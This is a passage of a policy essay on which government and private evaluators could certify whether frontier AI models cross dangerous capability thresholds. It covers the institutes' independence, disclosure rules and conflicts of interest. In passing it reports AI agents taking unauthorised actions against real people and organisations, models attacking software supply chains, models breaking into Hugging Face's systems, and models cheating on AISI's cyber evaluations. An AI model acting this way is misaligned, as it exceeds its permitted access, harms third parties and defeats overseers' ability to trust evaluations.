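The Famine Review Committee has the weakest legal position of the three but has still contradicted governments at war, largely because it can publish without their permission. WHO is less free to disclose information than its prominence suggests. Its regulations generally bar it from sharing what a government has told it in confidence until it has declared an emergency, confirmed international spread, or established that local control is failing or that international measures are needed immediately. Even then, it may inform the public only if other information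 about the event is already public. An AI evaluator that signs a confidentiality agreement with a developer could similarly know about a problem but have no right to announce it.

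## Could government AI institutes make the determination?

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) employ specialists who test frontier models, often before public release. They could supply much of the evidence that a determining body would need, and neither depends on fees from the companies it tests. But neither has the authority to determine that a model has crossed a threshold. When President Donald Trump created something close to that authority in June 2026, he gave it to the head of an intelligence agency and made participation voluntary for developers.

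### Two offices inside ministries

The UK government set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 without an Act of Parliament. The founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, said the institute was not a regulator, would not declare any system safe and would not be responsible for release decisions. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said in November 2024 that the government would legislate to move the institute to arm's length from ministers. On the page for its technical report *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the institute still describes itself as a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Ministers can therefore redirect or close it without a vote in Parliament. In February 2025, for example, Kyle changed "Safety" to "Security" in its name and said it would not work on bias or freedom of speech.

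CAISI has a similar position in the United States. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Department of Commerce. No statute establishes it, though members of Congress have introduced bills that would. It also began as an AI Safety Institute, in November 2023. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it and gave it new instructions in June 2025. NIST now lists it under a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is the administration's current term for AI in general.

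In both countries, developers take part voluntarily. The UK government has signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere that include commitments to work with AISI, but such memoranda are not normally legally enforceable. At the UK's AI summit in November 2023, several leading companies promised early access, but Politico reported the following April that most had not provided it.

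CAISI's predecessor made its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, and CAISI added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. The new agreements allow it to evaluate models before and after release, and developers may supply versions with weaker safeguards or none, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. Chris Fall, CAISI's new director, called "independent, rigorous measurement science" essential to understanding frontier AI in a statement quoted in MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Fall's staff may well be independent of the developers, but they are not independent of the Commerce Secretary. CAISI renegotiated the agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect the Secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan,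 according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

No law requires either institute to publish its findings, and a developer can make confidentiality a condition of access. AISI still publishes a lot, including findings unwelcome to the companies it depends on. On 28 September 2026, less than four weeks after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, AISI reported that in simulations the model carried out unauthorised attacks on software supply chains more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Both institutes have more freedom with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, but the models that cross a threshold first are usually closed. The institutes jointly assessed the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3, and CAISI assessed GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, without needing any company's permission.

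### The hardest simulated network

AISI's test of OpenAI's Astra models, published on 1 December 2026, is the closest a government institute has publicly come to confirming that a model has crossed a capability threshold. It used a cyber range, a simulated computer network that a model must break into by planning and carrying out an attack with many steps. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete The Last Ones, a range that imitates a small, weakly defended company, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The same model failed on Cooling Tower, a range that simulates industrial control systems, where AISI found that it got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part.

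The new range, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure. It represents the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The security firm SpecterOps helped AISI build it, and the UK's cyber defence agency, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), reviewed the design. AISI had deliberately left a weak route for models to find in earlier ranges, but it left none in this one, so a model had to find a way in that the designers did not know about.

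AISI ran its tests on a version of GPT-6.2 Astra that OpenAI had not yet released between 10 and 13 November, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). AISI also tested GPT-6 Astra and the older GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
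| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

A fault in AISI's infrastructure cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest success took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. At the median price, a dozen runs cost only about $2,000, so building the network is the expensive part of such a test.

GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on this network is probably above 78%, because a model with that rate would have only about a one-in-twenty chance of succeeding twelve times in a row. Both Astra models also formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its ranges before. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

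The simulation was easier than a real attack in some respects. It had automated security controls but no staff watching for intruders, so it could not measure whether a model would escape notice or keep its access once defenders responded. A misconfiguration also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended. They had no passwords, but they began roughly where an attacker would be after gaining a foothold, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The network was smaller than most companies' networks and had no cloud systems or real users, which gave the models fewer ways in but also less to search. In the next version, AISI plans to test starting outside the network and starting inside it separately.

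AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not show what a member of the public could do with Astra, which refuses 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's own set of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks. Switching them off was the right choice for a threshold decision, because safeguards are the response to a crossing, and a model that is dangerous without them needs them however well they work.

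### Whose finding was it?

AISI concluded that its results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models are Critical for cybersecurity. A model can meet either of two conditions for that rating, and one is the ability to exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems. Twenty-three successes on a single artificial network cannot establish that ability, because they measure how reliably the models beat one target and are weak evidence of how many targets they could beat.

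AISI's conclusion concerns the other condition, a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish. The attack met most of that condition, since the network was hardened, no human helped, and the models did original security research. But it was not fully "from start to finish", because the misconfiguration spared the models part of the first step. Someone had to judge that this gap was too small to matter. That judgment seems reasonable, but a developer that wanted the opposite answer could have disputed it at length.

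AISI's conclusion was not a determination, because it had no authority. OpenAI had declared GPT-6 Astra Critical on 1 September, three months before AISI published. It gave GPT-6.2 Astra the same rating in its system card on 17 November, four days after AISI's tests ended and two weeks before AISI announced the results. AISI may have shared its findings with OpenAI before the launch, and the evidence may have influenced the rating. But OpenAI wrote the threshold, decided that the model had crossed it and chose the safeguards. If AISI had disagreed, OpenAI would have had no duty to change anything.

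The agreement between them also makes this an easy case, since a developer's negative findings most need checking. The test's result for GPT-5.6 Sol received less attention but is more useful. OpenAI had rated that model High but not Critical, and it failed every attempt on Zero Energy, which is outside evidence in favour of OpenAI's negative finding.

It is weak evidence, however, because AISI noted that Sol might have succeeded with more time, different prompts or a larger budget of tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. AISI had already found that raising the limits on computing changes how capable a model appears, and Mythos Preview's performance in April was still improving when it reached its limit of 100 million tokens per attempt. A body that had to certify "not crossed" would need to decide how much effort an attacker might make, and then put at least that much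 into its own tests. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so someone also has to check how a model passed a test before counting the pass.

The test led to a government response directed at potential victims rather than OpenAI. The same day, the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which urged organisations to reassess their defences immediately. WHO's Director-General similarly advises governments once an emergency exists. AISI needed no power over the developer to give potential victims a reason to act.

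### What Trump's order created

In the United States, Executive Order 14409 goes further than any British arrangement, because it provides for an official finding about a model's capability. Trump signed it on 2 June 2026, and the Federal Register published it as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 3 sets out a process that covers only cyber capabilities:

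1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had 60 days to develop a classified benchmarking process, meaning a secret set of tests and standards for comparing models.
2. They also had to determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes "such a determination" after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, CISA's director and, where appropriate, other defence officials.
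3. A developer may ask the government whether a model under development qualifies.
4. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners.

The second step's wording leaves some doubt about what the NSA's director decides. Read literally, "such a determination" refers to the threshold itself. The order also has the government decide whether particular models qualify, but it doesn't name the official responsible, although the NSA's director is the obvious candidate. If one person does both, the same official writes a secret rule and applies it. IAPS, an AI policy think tank, pointed out that the order left open how the government would decide which systems qualify.

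The order gives CAISI no named role. The agencies must consult the Commerce Secretary, through NIST's director, but an intelligence agency makes the decision. CAISI's mandate is to lead unclassified evaluations, so it would be an awkward choice to handle a classified threshold. It may still contribute tests, since its mandate also includes working with the defence department and the intelligence agencies on evaluation methods.

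Keeping the tests secret prevents developers from training models to do well or badly on them, and publishing the precise abilities that worry the NSA could help an attacker. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether the director applied the rule consistently or changed it for a favoured company. When Israel disputed the famine finding for Gaza, the IPC could point to a malnutrition threshold that it had already published and used elsewhere. An NSA director accused of moving the threshold would have no published rule to point to. The order allows officials to share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate" but does not require them to publish the assessments or report them to Congress.

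The 30-day access period is also only a maximum, so a developer that offered an afternoon would still comply with the order. An earlier draft, which Trump had abandoned the previous month, allowed 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Access would still come before the developer shared the model even with trusted partners, giving officials some time to prepare defences before most outsiders had seen it.

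Section 3 rules out using any of this to create a mandatory licence, permit or clearance for developing or releasing a model. A company could therefore release a model the day after learning from the NSA that it was covered. Congress could still pass a law that required more, and a later president could replace the order.

Lawyers who advise developers nonetheless took the order seriously. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) described the framework as voluntary with "mandatory implications" and called Section 3 the order's most consequential part for developers. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) advised companies to consider whether their release schedules should allow for the access period, and said the framework could become a foundation for stronger federal oversight. They have a point, because if a developer refused to submit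 a model and criminals later used it in an attack, the developer would have to explain the refusal to customers, legislators and perhaps a court.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* noted that the agencies had until 1 August 2026 to define a covered frontier model. There is no clear public record of whether they met that deadline, how many developers have taken part or whether any model has qualified. Because the benchmarking is classified, the lack of a public record doesn't show how much of it the agencies have done, if any.

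OpenAI announced its first finding on Astra six days after the deadline, which made it an obvious first case, but OpenAI made and explained the finding under its own framework. In October, in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, it was still urging governments to strengthen "public institutions to conduct pre-deployment evaluations", which suggests that it did not consider the existing arrangements sufficient.

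| Body | Legal basis | Who can redirect or remove it | Access to closed models | Power to determine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | None in statute; part of a ministry | Ministers | Voluntary | None |
| CAISI | None in statute; part of NIST | Commerce Secretary | Voluntary | None |
| NSA director, for covered frontier models | Executive order | President | Voluntary | Yes, for cyber only, with no binding consequence |

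### Secrets, money and the public interest

Government staff can hold security clearances, an advantage that no company or charity can easily copy. Judging whether a model would help someone build a weapon sometimes requires knowing how the weapon works, and the relevant details may be secret. Partly for this reason, Anthropic has worked with the US National Nuclear Security Administration since 2024 to test what its models know about nuclear weapons. AISI could draw on the NCSC's knowledge of real attackers when it planned Zero Energy. However, evidence drawn from secret knowledge often has to stay secret too. A body with clearances could publish its conclusion and its degree of confidence while withholding the details, and both institutes would need settled rules for doing so.

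Security clearances matter less for thresholds on automated research. To judge whether Anthropic's progress has doubled, an evaluator needs the company's internal records and people who understand AI research, rather than classified information about weapons.

Public funding removes the most direct conflict of interest, because nobody at AISI loses a contract by telling OpenAI that its model is dangerous. The government is less detached, since it buys AI for public services and wants developers to invest in the country. The British memoranda cover economic cooperation as well as safety. An unwelcome finding might therefore annoy another part of the same government, and the official who made it would work for the ministers who had to deal with that.

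This conflict is explicit in the American institute's mandate. NIST assigns CAISI to represent US interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments and to help ensure American dominance of international standards. NIST also calls CAISI the industry's main point of contact in the government. The mandate doesn't tell staff to falsify tests, and it does tell them to look for real dangers in cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons. But a finding that an American model had crossed a threshold would give foreign regulators an argument for the restrictions that CAISI is supposed to resist.

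Suppose again that a missed crossing harms society nine times as much as a false alarm, so that the formula for deciding when to declare a crossing puts the right cut-off at a probability of 10%. An official whose job includes keeping national companies ahead might treat the delay from a false alarm as three times as harmful as it is. With F = 3 and M = 9, that official's cut-off would be 3/(3 + 9), or 25%, the same as the hypothetical developer's. In that case, moving the decision into government would not correct the bias.

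Such doubts can make even sound work less credible. When AISI and CAISI jointly reported in July 2026 that Kimi K3 was behind leading American models in cyber ability, a reader who knew CAISI's mandate could have suspected the institute of favoring American companies. The finding is easier to believe because AISI, a British institute, took part. In separate work, AISI had also found that the best open-weight models were now only four to seven months behind closed ones in cyber ability, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025, a result American companies had little reason to welcome.

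### Could politicians and developers be kept at a distance?

The strongest objection to both institutes is that their directors have nothing like a European central banker's protection against being dismissed or redirected. The NSA's director, the only one of the three with formal power, is also vulnerable. Trump dismissed the then director, Timothy Haugh, in April 2025 without giving a public reason. A successor would have that dismissal in mind if they had to declare an important American model dangerous against the president's wishes.

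Political direction appears to have changed the institutes less so far than their new names suggest. After Kyle replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name, AISI continued to study whether models deceive their overseers or sabotage safety research, and it has kept publishing. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because AISI has never been able to block or delay a release, and ministers have little reason to pressure a body whose findings harm nobody's interests. They would have a reason if it gained that power. Fixed terms and a statute could reduce the pressure, but Turkey's experience with its central bank suggests that these protections may not work in countries where the head of government can remove the person in charge anyway.

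Dependence on developers is easier to exaggerate. OpenAI gave AISI an unreleased model with its safeguards disabled, which made the November test far more informative than anything AISI could have done through the public product. A law can make a company hand over a model, but it is harder to compel its engineers to explain how to run it well. AISI was testing OpenAI's next model less than two months after it reported on Astra's supply-chain attacks, which suggests that it can publish an awkward finding without losing access.

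Even so, the developer chooses which models to send, when to send them and for how long, and it can leave out an institute that embarrassed it the last time. OpenAI cooperated over Astra after it had decided that the model was Critical, when outside confirmation could do it little harm. Cooperation would be harder to get from a developer that had concluded its model had not crossed the threshold and was about to release it. If AISI asked for another month, that developer could currently refuse.

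Giving a government institute custody of dangerous models also creates risks. During a routine cyber evaluation in 2026, AI agents that AISI was running took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI later examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued an unauthorised attack on a software supply chain, and it tightened the security of its tests. AISI disclosed the incident itself, which counts in its favour, but a developer might still cite it as a reason to refuse to hand over its next model. That argument would be weaker coming from OpenAI, because its own models broke into Hugging Face's systems during internal tests.

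AISI could do part of this work without new powers. British law does not prevent it from stating publicly whether the evidence supports a developer's finding, including a finding that a model has not crossed a threshold, unless it has signed away the right to publish. It could grade its confidence, as the Famine Review Committee does by separating solid from reasonable evidence. These opinions would not be binding, and would apply thresholds that the companies wrote. But a developer would find it harder to release a model on the basis of a "not crossed" finding if a government laboratory had just reported that it could not agree. CAISI could do the same only if the Commerce Secretary were willing to let it contradict an American company in public.

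## Could private and non-profit evaluators make the determination?

No minister can order a private evaluator to stay quiet about a company the government wants to protect. Some evaluators have also gained close access to the evidence. Since October 2026, staff of the American non-profit METR have worked inside Anthropic with access similar to an employee's. But neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has agreed to be bound by an evaluator's conclusion, and either company could end the access it has granted.

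### Who the evaluators are

METR studies whether developers of the most advanced AI agents are on track to lose control of them. Apollo Research specialises in scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developers to pursue goals they did not intend. SecureBio covers biological risks. Faculty is the specialist AI business of the consulting company Accenture. OpenAI also signed agreements in November with Transluce, a research organisation, and Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside models.

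Evaluators can test a model themselves. METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in September, according to METR's *Updates*. Evaluators can also review a developer's own risk report by asking for the evidence behind its argument and judging whether the conclusion follows. METR has published five such reviews of Anthropic's reports since October 2025. Finally, evaluators can audit a company's compliance with its safety framework by checking whether it ran the tests and applied the safeguards it promised.

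To determine whether a model has crossed a threshold, an evaluator would need to test the model and see the developer's internal evidence, because the developer's own use of the model may have revealed something the tests missed. A compliance audit would not settle the question, because staff can follow every step of a procedure and still miss a crossing.

### From veto to redaction

In its early work with developers, METR piloted some testing before release with Anthropic, OpenAI and others but had no formal arrangements for access, as it explained in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*. Developers could also control what it published. When METR evaluated GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report before publication.

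Two months later, METR received a great deal of material from Anthropic for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic had argued that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed very little risk of sabotage. METR read the unredacted report and a draft critique by one of Anthropic's own teams, sent the company written questions and interviewed key employees. It also saw the internal evidence behind Anthropic's conclusion that Opus 4 had not crossed an autonomy threshold. An outside organisation had therefore already seen the basis for a "not crossed" finding, although METR was reviewing the sabotage claim.

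METR agreed that the risk was low. Anthropic cut some technical details from the public version of its report and asked METR to comment publicly on the cuts, which METR considered reasonable. But METR could not publish Anthropic's answers to a checklist of assumptions on which METR expected its assessment to depend. An earlier version of METR's review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, and the final version listed three and nine, partly because Anthropic had fixed some of the problems. The fixes improved Anthropic's report but left readers knowing less about what the company had first got wrong.

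METR dealt with this in 2026 by publishing more than one version of its reviews. For its March review of another sabotage report, it released both its original assessment and an updated one, with an appendix on the differences (METR, 2026). It did the same in May for a review of Anthropic's section on automated research (METR, 2026). According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions for that review, and METR saw five passages that the public had not.

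Also in May, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a joint risk report. They let METR test their internal models and examine non-public evidence. According to METR, each company could decide which of that evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control.

METR set out its approach to transparency on 14 October 2026. Under the terms METR applied to its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that it had done so and whether any finding depended heavily on the missing material. If a company can secretly veto what an evaluator publishes, readers cannot tell whether the evaluator found nothing or was blocked from reporting it. Disclosing redactions lets readers know when to be suspicious, though they still have to trust METR's account of evidence they cannot see.

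### Evaluators inside Anthropic

Apollo Research argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing a finished model shortly before release comes too late. A company may already have used the model internally for months, and much of the risk depends on how staff monitor and control it. For example, the problem behind the break-in at Hugging Face arose much earlier in development, so tests of the final version could not have caught it.

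Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised in September 2026 to embed outside evaluators in the company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR's team had started. Its six members use company equipment and workspace. METR can publish its conclusions without an Anthropic veto, as Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, but Anthropic can require it to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The power to redact is hard to separate from the power to veto when a conclusion rests on secret information. For example, the best evidence on the automated-research threshold is the speed of Anthropic's research, which is also the information a competitor would most want.

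Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture is more commercial. Faculty will lead the work, which includes testing models and their safeguards, and Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic acknowledged that no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. Stanciuc reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) that Anthropic will pay for the work directly, though it would prefer pooled or government funding. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming product.

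On the day of the Accenture announcement, more than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations published an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They wrote that an evaluator should have editorial control, protection from retaliation, direct access to the company's board and no other significant commercial business with the developer. Accenture appears to fail that last condition. It does not depend on Anthropic to survive, since even $200 million a year would be about 0.3% of its revenue. But Accenture helps other businesses adopt AI, and a public finding that Claude was dangerous could hurt that work.

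### Evaluators inside OpenAI

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar pledge on 12 September. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce for a first phase. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of evaluators but argued that the terms fell short of Altman's promise, because each team gets the access OpenAI considers necessary for its assignment, rather than the general access an employee has.

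Apollo Research has a team of six at OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not of findings that are merely unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

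This rule could matter a lot in a dispute over a threshold. If an engineer told Apollo that the team had stopped testing a model because the results were getting uncomfortable, there might be no document to prove it, and OpenAI would have strong reason not to confirm it.

METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Its agreement with OpenAI limits the first phase to that run, though METR can choose its own priorities within it. Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thought Goodfire's work looked much like contract work for the company. OpenAI says these first assessments cover alignment and safeguards, and it has not asked any of the four evaluators to decide whether a model has crossed a capability threshold.

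| Arrangement | Who pays | Who can end it | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's reviews for Anthropic, 2025 to mid-2026 | METR's donors; Anthropic gives free computing | Either side | METR, but Anthropic could withhold non-public evidence |
| METR inside Anthropic | METR's donors; Anthropic gives free computing | Either side | METR, subject to redactions that it can disclose |
| Faculty inside Anthropic | Anthropic | Either side | No settled standard |
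| Apollo Research inside OpenAI | OpenAI supplies tools and computing | Ends after four months unless both sides extend it | Apollo, subject to redactions and OpenAI's confirmation of staff accounts |

### What a full audit would involve

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposed a more demanding system. Auditors would use non-public information to verify a developer's claims about safety and security, and would judge its practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice. They would examine the whole company, including models it uses only internally. Some of the authors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which could all gain work from such a system.

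The proposal grades audits by how much confidence they justify:

- **Level 1** is the best of current practice. The auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can mainly speak about a particular system. Brundage and colleagues recommend this as a minimum for frontier AI.
- **Level 2** requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at the organisation. They recommend it as a near-term goal for the leading developers.
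- **Levels 3 and 4** are not yet feasible. As the levels rise, the auditor takes less for granted, and at level 4 can rule out the possibility that the company is deceiving it in any way that matters.

METR's access at Anthropic probably comes close to level 2. That is enough to find mistakes in an honest company's reasoning, but a body making the determination would also have to assess developers with something to hide. At the lower levels, a developer could withhold a worrying test result, and the auditor might confirm in good faith that the threshold had not been crossed.

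Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to lapse when their assumptions stop being true, since a change to a model can make a sound conclusion misleading within days. To protect their independence, auditors would disclose their financial ties and observe waiting periods before moving to or from a developer. Standard contract terms would stop companies from seeking out lenient auditors. An "auditor of auditors" could withdraw accreditation from firms that did poor work.

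Private evaluation may soon have some official backing. In September 2026, Anthropic and other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, pledging to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Reuters (December 2026) reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work before they know what standards to apply. The pledge is voluntary, and hiring an auditor does not give that auditor authority to determine that a threshold has been crossed. OpenAI already presents its November agreements as meeting its commitments under the Accord, although they do not address that authority.

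### Can METR check Anthropic?

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside banks. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) replied that embedding METR is close to worthless as oversight, because METR has personal ties to Anthropic, takes valuable free computing from it, gets money from people who invested in it and has no legal power over it. Gyges also considered METR, with about 35 employees, far too small.

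METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it shared a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to step aside. METR's conflict-of-interest policy is to reduce conflicts where it can and disclose the rest in its assessments. Anthropic's policy is stricter in one respect, because it bars employees' relatives, partners and housemates from being reviewers. But neither policy can do much about friendship, or about a reviewer whose next job might be at the company. Gyges is right that these ties are a problem, but the field is small enough that a rule against all social ties would exclude many of the people who can do the work.

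METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies, but it does use "significant free tokens", the units in which developers sell use of their models. Gyges points out that these tokens are worth a lot of money. METR cannot pay salaries with them, so they influence it less than cash would, but losing them would make its research more expensive. METR raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it could now afford to buy at least some of its tokens. Paying for them would remove this conflict of interest, although METR would still need Anthropic's permission to use an unreleased model.

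The argument about funders is less direct. Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder whose main donors hold investments in Anthropic, paid for a programme at the RAND Corporation that later gave METR $10 million. Gyges suspects that Coefficient Giving and RAND expected the money to go to METR, but acknowledges having no proof. Coefficient Giving's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president.

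METR refuses donations made or directed by employees of frontier developers, but it does not exclude everyone who owns part of a developer. Its listed supporters include the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor, Jaan Tallinn, led Anthropic's first investment round in 2021. They also include the UK's AISI and large foundations with no obvious stake in Anthropic. With this many funders, METR could probably survive losing any one of them over an unwelcome finding. It should still publish how much of its income comes from people with shares in the companies it assesses.

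Other critics accuse evaluators of the opposite bias, being too quick to see danger. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some have attacked evaluators for close ties to effective altruism. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members worry about an AI catastrophe. An evaluator could have this bias and still be too afraid of offending a developer.

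The earlier formula can include both pressures. Suppose an evaluator weighs the harms as society does, with F = 1 for a false alarm and M = 9 for a missed crossing. It also expects a cost of 1 to itself whenever it declares a crossing, because the developer may not invite it back. It will declare one only if

9p > (1 − p) + 1,

which means p > 0.20, twice society's cut-off. Now suppose its donors' fears lead it to count a missed crossing as 18 instead of 9. The condition becomes 18p > (1 − p) + 1, and the cut-off falls to about 0.105. The biases almost cancel out here, but only because of the numbers in the example. Outsiders have no way to measure either one, so they cannot rely on the two balancing.

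Gyges's strongest argument is about legal power. A bank cannot tell its government supervisors to leave, but Anthropic can tell METR to leave, and Anthropic says openly that it keeps final responsibility for the safety of its models. No law required Anthropic to let METR in, though Illinois will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028.

Even so, Gyges goes too far in concluding that METR cannot be a meaningful check. Three weeks after Anthropic announced the embedded team, METR publicly disagreed with the company over whether its models might have crossed an early warning threshold for automated research. An evaluator that only wanted to be invited back could easily have avoided doing so. No one was obliged to act on the disagreement, but it gave investors, legislators and Anthropic's own board a reason to ask questions.

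A contract could give METR more security even without a new law. Anthropic could promise METR access for two or three years, with a right to sue if the company broke the agreement. Anthropic could also agree in advance to treat a model as having crossed a threshold whenever METR said it had. METR would then decide whether a model had crossed that threshold, at least until the contract expired.

### Paying the examiner

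Companies pay the financial auditors and credit rating agencies that judge them, which can compromise those judgments. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services. Enron collapsed the following year after hiding large debts. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 banned American auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit and created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect auditors. Brundage and colleagues model their proposed "auditor of auditors" on this board.

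Companies still pay their auditors under this system, but the law makes it harder for them to punish one. A listed company can dismiss its auditor but must hire another. It also has to announce the change, report any recent disagreements over its accounts and publish a letter in which the former auditor says whether it agrees with the announcement. A similar rule for AI evaluators would impose little burden. If Anthropic ended METR's access, it would have to say why, and METR could respond publicly.

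Rating agencies, which judge how likely borrowers are to repay their debts, resemble a threshold body more closely because they also give opinions about uncertain risks. John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie (2012), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, studied what happened when Standard & Poor's changed who paid for its ratings. In the early 1970s Moody's charged the companies whose bonds it rated, while Standard & Poor's still charged investors and gave the same bonds lower ratings. After Standard & Poor's also began charging the companies in 1974, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared.

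Governments had also given these private opinions legal force. American bank regulators, for example, let ratings affect how much capital a bank had to hold. Moody's gave its top rating to thousands of mortgage securities in 2006 and later downgraded 83% of them, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission. Congress responded in 2010 by ordering federal agencies to remove ratings from their rules. Private evaluators can therefore make determinations with legal consequences, but those consequences make their conflicts of interest more dangerous.

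The best evidence for a remedy comes from an experiment in Gujarat, India. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a random group of factories, the regulator instead assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other staff repeat some of the measurements. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that these auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and that the factories also cut their pollution.

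The Gujarat auditors were failing to report when the companies that paid them exceeded pollution limits. A common fund for AI evaluation, with someone other than the developer choosing the evaluator, would address the same problem, and Anthropic has said it would prefer pooled funding. The Gujarat experiment changed several things at once, so its results don't isolate the effect of the central fund. Repeating a pollution reading is also far easier than repeating a judgment about whether AI has doubled the pace of a company's research.

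METR avoids the worst of this problem by taking no fees from developers. Faculty does take fees, and its arrangement with Anthropic looks much more like the system that failed at Enron. A developer that wanted outsiders to believe a "not crossed" finding would do better to get it from METR than from Faculty.

### Is it too early for verdicts?

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) questions the rush to verify and audit developers' claims. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues that the science of losing control of AI is too young for this. Nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. Models may do well on alignment tests because their training taught them to pass such tests. Companies' safety claims are mostly too vague to prove or disprove.

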